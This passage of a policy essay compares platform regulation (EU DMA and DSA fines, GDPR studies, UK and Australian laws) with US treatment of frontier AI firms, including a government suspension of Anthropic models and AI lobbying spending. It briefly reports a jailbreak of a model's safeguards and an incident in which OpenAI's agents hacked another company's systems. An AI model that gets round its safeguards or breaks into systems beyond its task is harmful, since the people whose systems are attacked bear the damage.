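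The EU designed the DMA to avoid such long cases. In an ordinary competition case, the Commission has to define a market, prove that the company dominates it and show that its conduct harmed competition. Under the DMA, the Commission first designates a company as a "gatekeeper", mainly based on its size. The usual thresholds include either €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue or a market value of €75 billion, as well as a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law lists what gatekeepers must and must not do. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above similar ones from other companies, and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission enforces these duties itself and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeat offences.

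A company can challenge its gatekeeper designation in court, but it generally has to obey the rules in the meantime. The Commission named Apple a gatekeeper in September 2023, and Apple's duties began in March 2024. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that Apple's challenge failed in July 2026, more than two years after those duties took effect.

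The DSA keeps an older European rule that protects a website from liability for what users post until it knows the material is illegal, so someone in Kenneth Zeran's position would have had a much better case in Europe. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks of their services every year, take reasonable steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. This is management-based regulation, the same approach that California and New York later took to frontier AI. The Commission enforces these extra duties instead of the platform's home country, so enforcement does not depend on Ireland. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue.

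The main fines under the two laws by the end of July 2026 were:

| Date | Company and law | What the Commission found | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple, DMA | It stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere | €500 million |
| April 2025 | Meta, DMA | It did not offer users an equivalent service that used less of their data | €200 million |
| December 2025 | X, DSA | Its blue checkmarks were misleading, and it gave researchers and the public too little data | €120 million |
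| May 2026 | Temu, DSA | It did not properly assess the risk of illegal products on its site | €200 million |
| July 2026 | AliExpress, DSA | It did not properly assess or reduce a similar risk | €550 million |
| July 2026 | Google, DMA | It favoured its own services in search and restricted app developers | €890 million |

The Google decision allows a rare comparison between the two kinds of law, because half of it concerned much the same conduct as the shopping case. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the investigation began in March 2024. It took 28 months, compared with almost seven years for the shopping case. It may have been faster partly because the Commission already knew how Google's search pages worked. It still took more than twice the DMA's 12-month target.

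The DSA cases show a weakness of making companies assess their own risks. Temu based its assessment on general information about online shopping rather than on evidence about its own site, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, which EU users had seen billions of times. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely the same through its first four annual assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest the findings. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, welcomes the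 Commission's willingness to check the quality of assessments and not just their existence. If the Commission is right about Meta, though, it took years to find out that the assessments were not working.

### What changed for users

The EU fined Google €890 million (about $1 billion), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $403 billion in 2025, according to *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* (McNeil, 2026). The fine equals about 22 hours of Alphabet's revenue. In *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, had already doubted that the smaller 2025 fines on Apple and Meta would change the companies' behaviour.

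But a company that ignores a DMA decision also risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily revenue for every day it fails to comply. For Alphabet, that could be about $55 million a day, so the total would exceed the original fine in less than three weeks. This threat may explain why companies that appeal their fines often change their products anyway. Google had begun testing new ways of presenting shopping, hotel and flight results before the Commission announced its decision, and had already changed its terms for app developers.

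In its first review of the DMA, in April 2026, the Commission called the law "fit for purpose" and listed other changes under it (European Commission, 2026). Europeans can now choose a browser and search engine from a list instead of getting the default, move their data between services, and refuse to let a gatekeeper combine their data from different products. Since January 2026, Meta has offered users in the EU a version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalised advertising. In 2025 the Commission also told Apple how to make iPhones work better with other companies' smartwatches and headphones.

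Meta has also promised under the DSA to make illegal content easier to report. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The change is small, but an American agency would struggle to impose it.

It is less clear whether these changes have made markets more competitive. Aloha, a small browser company, told Reuters that its EU user numbers rose 250% in March 2024, when Apple introduced its new choice screen. A small company can grow that fast without taking a noticeable share from Apple or Google, whose browsers still dominate on phones. EDRi's *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026) blames "laissez-faire enforcement" and political interference for the gatekeepers' continued dominance. The Commission can reply that most of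 the duties are less than three years old.

The rules have also made some products worse, or at least delayed them. Apple has held back several features in Europe, including one that displays an iPhone's screen on a Mac, and says the DMA would force it to open them to competitors in unsafe ways. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, says the company has to remove search features that Europeans love, such as live hotel prices. Both companies have an interest in blaming the law, and Apple could have released its features on terms that its rivals could use too, but Europeans go without these features whoever is responsible.

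Many of those consulted by the Commission wanted the DMA extended to AI and cloud computing, but the Commission chose to focus on enforcing the existing duties (Kirkwood, *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, 2026). Some of those duties already affect AI. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give competing AI services the same access to Android features that its own Gemini has (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

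### American pressure

President Trump sees European fines on American technology companies as a kind of tariff. In February 2025 he ordered officials to consider retaliating against foreign digital taxes and regulations. That September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business under ordinary competition law, after its trade commissioner reportedly delayed the decision. Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. In December 2025 his administration barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the DSA, from entering the United States. The Commission announced Google's DMA fines while Washington was preparing new tariffs, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

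The threats have not stopped enforcement, but they may have reduced the fines, all of which were far below the legal maximum. The largest fines under the DSA have gone to two Chinese shopping sites, while X, whose owner Elon Musk has been close to Trump, paid the least of any company in the table. But three DSA cases are too few to establish a pattern, and X is a much smaller business than AliExpress's owner, Alibaba. The fines may also be low because the law was new. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the Commission reduced AliExpress's fine for that reason, which would also apply to the first American and European companies it fined.

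### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, the power to fine platforms up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue. Since July 2025, pornography sites and many social networks have had to check that users are old enough to see harmful material. Many large companies complied, including Pornhub, Reddit and X. The number of people using apps that disguise their location roughly doubled when the checks began, then fell back. Ofcom's fines in 2025 went to small companies. The largest was £1 million, for a pornography company that had not introduced effective checks. Ofcom also fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court. A regulator can do little to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets in its country, although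 it can ask a court to block the company's site.

Australia went further and banned children under 16 from having accounts on major social networks from 10 December 2025. Platforms that don't take reasonable steps to keep them out risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates, unused or held by even younger children. The figure shows that the companies acted quickly, but it is a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media, since a child could open a new account with a false age or borrow an older sibling's. It also doesn't show whether those who stopped are better off.

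### What the GDPR cost

Defenders of light-touch regulation argue that European rules do more damage to small businesses than to the giants. The best evidence comes from research on the GDPR, which has been in force the longest.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Most apps that leave a store have few users, but the drop in new apps will probably mean fewer hits later, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Using a model of the market, Janssen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR reduced the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run.

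That estimate is probably too high. It assumes the drop in new apps is permanent and leaves out any benefit from better privacy. The study also mainly compares apps before and after the law, since nearly any app in a worldwide store could have European users. Google was tightening its own rules for developers in 2018, which would also have pushed some apps out. Given the size and timing of the drop, the GDPR very likely caused some of it, but the study cannot establish exactly how much.

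Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared the change in investment in young European technology companies after May 2018 with the change in the United States over the same period. An early version of the study found that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. This method works if the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend. American venture investment was booming in 2018 for reasons unrelated to European privacy law, so some of the gap may reflect American growth. The early version also covered only about four months under the new law, when investors were least sure what it would mean.

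The GDPR may also have helped the companies it was supposed to restrain. Websites use outside vendors for tasks like advertising and measuring traffic, and many of these vendors collect visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, checked which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, which raised a standard measure of market concentration by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most market share. This fits Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can protect the public and help big companies at once, since the law was partly meant to reduce the number of companies that receive people's data.

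By the end of 2018, however, websites were using as many vendors as before, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though it stayed higher among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. A plausible reason is that website owners feared the law at first and relaxed when few fines came. If so, weak enforcement reversed much of the harm to competition and much of the gain in privacy.

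These studies measure costs better than benefits, because investment and app downloads are easier to quantify than privacy. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) did find people using their new rights. A company that tracked visitors to travel websites could observe 12.5% fewer consumers because of the GDPR. About one person in eight evidently cared enough to refuse tracking when it was easy. The study does not estimate the monetary value of that choice, so it can't be weighed against the lost apps and investment.

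### Does regulation explain Europe's technology gap?

Europe has produced far fewer large technology companies than the United States. Only four of the world's 50 largest are European, according to a 2024 report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi partly blames regulation, counting about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators involved in digital networks.

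Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disagrees in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She gives four other reasons for the gap. European companies have to expand across 27 legal systems and many languages. They have less access to venture capital. Bankruptcy laws and attitudes to failure make founders more cautious. And the United States has attracted more talented immigrants, who have founded or co-founded more than half of its billion-dollar startups.

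The dates support Bradford's argument. Google and Facebook were already very large when the GDPR took effect in 2018, and the DMA came later. Europe had a data protection law from 1995, but it was too weak to deter companies. When France fined Google under its version of that law in 2014, the maximum fine was €150,000. American companies also have to follow European rules when they sell in Europe, so the rules alone can't explain why American companies beat European ones there.

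That last point is not decisive, because an American startup can grow large at home before it has to deal with the GDPR, while a European one faces it from the start. Some of the causes Bradford names, such as bankruptcy law and the 27 legal systems, are also kinds of regulation. Her argument is strongest against the claim that Europe would have its own Google if it had not regulated the internet. It is weaker against the more modest claim that the GDPR left Europe with fewer startups, which the studies of apps and investment support.

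The Commission itself has become more worried about the costs. In November 2025 it proposed simplifying parts of the GDPR, including the rules on cookies and on using personal data to train AI. Privacy groups accused it of giving in to the technology industry. But some of the changes would help small European companies too, and the research on apps and investment might have led a government to propose them without any lobbying.

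## Has Washington treated frontier AI companies the same way?

Until June 2026, Washington mostly did. Joe Biden and Donald Trump disagreed about the dangers of AI, but both relied mainly on voluntary cooperation, and Congress passed no general law on frontier models. Then, within two weeks, the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models and got OpenAI to limit a launch. It did both without a new law and has published little about its reasons.

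### Promises and a short-lived duty to report

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised to test their models before release, let outside experts look for flaws and guard the models against theft. No agency could fine a company simply for breaking these promises, although the FTC could have accused it of deceiving the public.

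That October Biden signed an executive order that went a little further. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers had to report any training run that used more than 10^26 computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the order's rules for AI and cloud companies small compared with what Trump has done since. The free-market Mercatus Center thought parts of the order were already a "significant overreach" of the president's legal authority.

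Trump repealed the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### The fight over state laws

Several states wrote their own AI laws, and technology companies asked Washington to preempt them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

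The vote was a defeat for the companies that had lobbied for the ban, but it overstated the Senate's unity. A compromise between two Republican senators had collapsed hours earlier. Once the ban was sure to fail, even its leading supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Opponents of the ban included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. State officials are few, organised and protective of their own powers, so Olson's theory of collective action would predict that they could resist the ban effectively.

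Trump then tried to act without Congress. A president cannot cancel a state law, so in December 2025 he signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. At the signing, he said AI companies needed a central source of approval (Hendrix, 2025, *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*). Hendrix's guest, the law professor Olivier Sylvain, expected the order to fail in court.

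The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia defied the White House for months and still won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

The administration's National AI Legislative Framework then asked Congress for a single national policy. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates* compares it to the internet policies of the 1990s. Rama Elluru, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, sees the same "wait and see" culture in both. The framework would let the courts decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted work. Elluru also sees a similarity to Section 230, although that law protects against private lawsuits, while the framework would protect against agencies that try to dictate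 what platforms carry. The framework is firmer about children, and asks Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use.

### The ceremony Trump called off

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected users. The White House began to consider some form of oversight, and a writer quoted in The Week's *AI* said the administration had "pulled a 180".

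Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already on their way to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry worried a voluntary review could become licensing and help China catch up.

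Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, according to Lawfare. The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The National Security Agency develops a classified test of hacking ability and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
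2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The order adds that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took it as proof that the administration had little desire to regulate AI. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order could form the basis of a workable system but should have been mandatory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it. According to Lawfare, they were enthusiastic partly because the framework's terms did not exist yet.

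Frazier and Rozenshtein had supported even the 90-day version. They admitted that it would slow down the companies that took part, and that the government's testing centre might not cope. Six models had come out in one recent three-month period, so a 90-day review could have meant testing all six at once. But they thought the likely alternative was worse. They warned on 26 May that, without a settled process, the government would respond to the next AI threat in a panic, which it did 17 days later.

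### Nineteen days without Fable

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was open to the general public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

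American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to do so to be sure of complying.

The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. As far as the company could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It accepted that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, and argued that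 recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

This account comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play down the danger of its own product, and officials may have known something they could not share. But the government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether the order was justified.

The directive's legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to stop sales of computer chips to particular buyers in China. Just Security calls its use against every foreign national in the world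 "unprecedented". The directive was also odd because the department had promised in May 2025 to scrap Biden's rule on AI exports, saying it "would have stifled American innovation".

The government relented in stages. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls, and Fable was available again the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export the models.

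Anthropic promised to give federal officials its frontier models to test before release, to assign research teams to the government's security concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The company had already been willing to work with the government, and says officials helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

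### Was Anthropic a special case?

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. In February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Some observers therefore suspected that the administration was punishing the company.

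OpenAI's case is evidence against that suspicion, though not very strong. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news", since OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad release. The White House was evidently worried about powerful models in general, but it gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request. OpenAI cooperated, so nobody knows what the government would have done if the company had refused.

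### Licensing without a licence

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, returned to the subject for Lawfare in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. In Conner's view, no single step created it, but the administration now makes the decisions a licensing agency would make: what standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. Companies take part "voluntarily", but they do so knowing what happened to Anthropic.

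Conner works for an organisation that opposes Trump on most things, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. Conner's main complaint is that nobody can check. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or who delays one company's launch while approving a launch by a rival in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but it would be hard to find out while the rules are secret.

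Calling this "licensing" overstates the procedural protections Anthropic had. A drug company knows what evidence it needs and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas Anthropic got a letter without details, under a law that exempts most export decisions from ordinary judicial review.

The legal scholars Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) use the title of their paper, *Presidential Regulation*, as a broader name for this kind of government. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the two scholars consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. The events of June fit all three criticisms. The key documents are secret. The Commerce Department did not publish a draft, answer comments or defend the result in court, as an agency making an ordinary rule generally must. The policy also changed completely twice in less than three weeks.

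The case for presidential regulation is speed. The FTC's suit over Instagram and WhatsApp lasted almost five years, while the Commerce Department took a product away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. If a model could help criminals attack hospitals or power stations, even a six-month process would be useless. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in law. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, provided that they disclose the decision and courts can review it, which would keep most of the speed.

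Washington's written policy is still light-touch, but its actions in June were heavier than anything it ever did to Google or Facebook, and neither the policy nor those actions help much in predicting what it will do next. A developer could lose a safe model because an official misunderstood a demonstration, or release a dangerous one because nobody at the White House objected. For the public, the second outcome would be under-regulation, and the events of June did not rule it out.

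### California's vetoed bill

Industry pressure might explain why the written rules are so thin. An early test came in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violations hurt people or threatened public safety.

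OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained changes to it and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it, as did some academics who feared it would discourage developers from publishing their models for others to use.

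Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out models by the computing power used to train them but leaves out the audits and the shutdown requirement. The two bills differed mainly in the burden they placed on developers, so Newsom's stated objection explains less of the veto than it seemed to at the time.

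That fits the theory that companies got the rules weakened. But Newsom had also asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, and they recommended starting with transparency. To meet Wei and colleagues' standard for capture, a critic would still have to show that SB 1047 would have been the better law for the public.

### $21.3 million on one primary

Companies can also try to influence who gets elected. In the 2026 elections they did this through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on a campaign as long as they do not coordinate with the candidate. The industry funded two opposing networks of these committees, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

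| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Began | August 2025 | Some months later |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million), with millions more from Anthropic for an associated nonprofit |
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
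| Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic says that the nonprofit may not spend its donation on elections.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Sledge counts $21.3 million that the two networks spent for or against him, about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan's figures add up to slightly more.

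Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting a friendlier candidate. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the attacks backfired and brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of winning. He may be right, but $15 million of supportive advertising must have helped Bores too, and one race is not enough to separate the two effects.

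Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, and the two share a strategist, Josh Vlasto. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. According to the magazine The Argument, Fairshake's victories that year probably made many other candidates afraid to propose rules for cryptocurrency. A super PAC can influence laws this way even where it spends nothing, and election results would not show that influence.

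The fear has probably faded. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that the two industries spent $250 million on the 2026 elections and most of the money in competitive races backed losers. Brown won back a Senate seat although the crypto industry had spent $64 million against him. Fairshake boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races, but White points out that its candidates were clear or likely favourites in 74 of them and that it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

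The AI networks account for $79 million of the total. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

People in the industry drew different lessons. After the Bores primary, Vlasto said Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". A person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate so heavily. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the November results a "crushing blow" to efforts to avoid regulation, although most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races had lost. It was a very bad year for Republicans, so their defeats are weak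 evidence about the power of AI money.

Olson's theory assumes that the companies want the same thing, but AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the Bores race, and the side that wanted more regulation spent more. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules. It may also expect them to cost its rivals more, as the theory of Baptists and bootleggers suggests. Its donations fit both explanations.

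The best evidence of industry influence comes from private phone calls, which cost almost nothing. Sacks's call in May delayed a presidential order, and the version Trump signed was weaker. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that in another call, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. But this access did not give the industry control. Leaders of the five companies invited to the signing had apparently been ready to attend, so Sacks did not speak for all of them, and three weeks after his call the administration shut down Fable.

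### A new Congress and a likely veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few undecided. The firm expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to ask how the Commerce Department handles AI chip exports, how companies test their models, and whether AI companies got anything in return for donating to Trump's White House ballroom.

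Passing new laws will be harder. Members of Congress have introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and in June a Democrat and a Republican released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate if everyone votes. The July 2025 vote shows that Republicans will sometimes break with their leaders on AI, but stopping a ban on state laws is easier than agreeing on a federal law.

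Londono of the Cato Institute thinks the threat of a veto is useful because many new members want heavy-handed regulation while the administration wants a light touch, so only a modest bill can become law. Other libertarians stress the harm to competition. Reason, a libertarian magazine, noted that Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that new rules would be easier for a company like Facebook to follow than for a small one. It also expected the June controls to hurt consumers most.

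These are good reasons to keep a law narrow but weaker reasons to have no law. Londono relies on the administration's stated preference for light regulation, which did not protect Anthropic in June. A statute could also help people who want the government to leave AI companies alone, because it could define when officials may withdraw a model, require them to give their reasons, and let the company appeal.

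## How good a guide to AI is the history of platforms?

People who expect weak regulation of AI often point to Google, Facebook and Apple. That comparison can support three different arguments, and each needs its own evidence.

The simplest argument from the history of platforms is that governments have usually regulated technology companies too little, so they will probably do the same with AI companies. This works only if the earlier companies are a fair sample and people can agree on which ones were regulated too little. The American cases show how hard it is to agree, since the government lost some on the evidence and others on the First Amendment.

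Another argument is that the causes of weak regulation are still at work. This requires evidence that those causes protected the platforms and that nothing about AI outweighs them. It could be true even if AI does not resemble a social network, whereas an argument from analogy requires the two industries to be alike in ways that affect regulation, beyond both writing software in California.

The best evidence for a shared cause is the state of Congress. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, reports that committees have just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s. Lenhart blames the shortage for shallow investigations and for bills that lobbyists heavily influence or even write. Congress also closed its own technology advisory office in 1995, and Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*,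 wants it rebuilt. A Congress without experts will struggle with any new technology, so this cause applies to AI too. But understaffing can't be the whole explanation, because Congress had far fewer committee staff in 1938, when it passed a strict law on medicines.

### Is AI like social media?

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, argues that the best historical model for governing AI depends on what AI turns out to be. If AI poses little danger, governments could treat it as they treated the early internet, which posed no obvious threat to life. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor, nuclear technology is a better model. If it is dangerous but cheap, Vermeer suggests genetic engineering as the model.

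Social media's worst effects build up slowly and are hard to trace to one company, but AI has already caused incidents that anyone can understand. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another company's systems. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes neighbours in New Jersey who had read about the attack and asked their representative in Congress about machines taking over the world. Incidents like this make under-regulation less likely if the public hears about them.

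However, companies have reasons not to share information. CSIS's 2023 paper *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies joined, but few shared anything useful. Sharing works better in aviation, partly because companies send their reports to a research organisation, Mitre, instead of directly to regulators or competitors. Some harms from AI, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot, are as slow and scattered as those of social media, and governments could easily neglect them for just as long.

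A handful of companies develop frontier AI, just as a few dominate search engines and app stores, and Google is in all three groups. By Olson's logic, a small number of companies can lobby together easily, which makes weak rules more likely. But a regulator also has fewer companies to inspect, so a good rule should be easier to enforce.

Constitutional protection of speech blocked several American rules for platforms, and it could block some for AI. Vermeer recounts how the government used export controls to restrict strong encryption until legislation and First Amendment lawsuits weakened the controls in the 1990s. A ban on publishing the files that make up an AI model could be challenged on the same grounds. A duty to test a model for hacking ability is less open to that challenge because it does not tell anyone what to say. CSIS adds that Democrats mostly want platforms to remove more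 posts and Republicans want them to remove fewer, so an AI bill that touches on content could lose one party's support. The United States is therefore more likely to under-regulate what chatbots say than the dangerous things they can do.

AI executives have also asked for rules. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea. Baird (2026) says in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that industries do not normally lobby for their own regulation, and that when they do, the debate over whether government needs to act "should be over". Barrett calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" meant to delay government oversight, and says Amodei should simply slow down his own company.

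Public requests for regulation from AI chief executives make under-regulation slightly less likely, because a legislator who wants a rule can quote them. But such requests are not unusual, and they don't show that rules will follow. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg publicly asked for new internet rules in 2019, and Congress passed no general law on privacy or harmful content. A chief executive could sincerely want a rule for everyone without slowing down first, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals.

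National security makes governments less likely to ignore AI's most dangerous abilities, as the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic showed. It also gives them a reason to leave companies alone, and President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown by saying the United States must beat China. Strict security rules can also be bad rules, as when export controls on encryption led engineers to build deliberately weak options into technical standards. Vermeer notes that researchers were still finding security holes linked to those options in 2023.

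The government is a customer of AI companies, which probably makes it more lenient toward them, though there is little evidence either way. It could demand safety tests in its contracts, but officials who depend on a product have a reason to avoid penalties that might interrupt it. The government was also a major early customer of the internet, and it did not interfere with the engineers. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use the company's models.

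The speed of change makes under-regulation more likely. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, cites a projection that the cost of training a model of that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would drop below $100 million in under a year and a half, and new models of that size would no longer have been covered. The bill would still have applied to larger models that cost more.

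Given these differences, the history of platforms is a fairly good guide to how governments will handle AI's slow, scattered harms, but a poor guide to how they will handle a model that can attack a power station.

### How other industries got their rules

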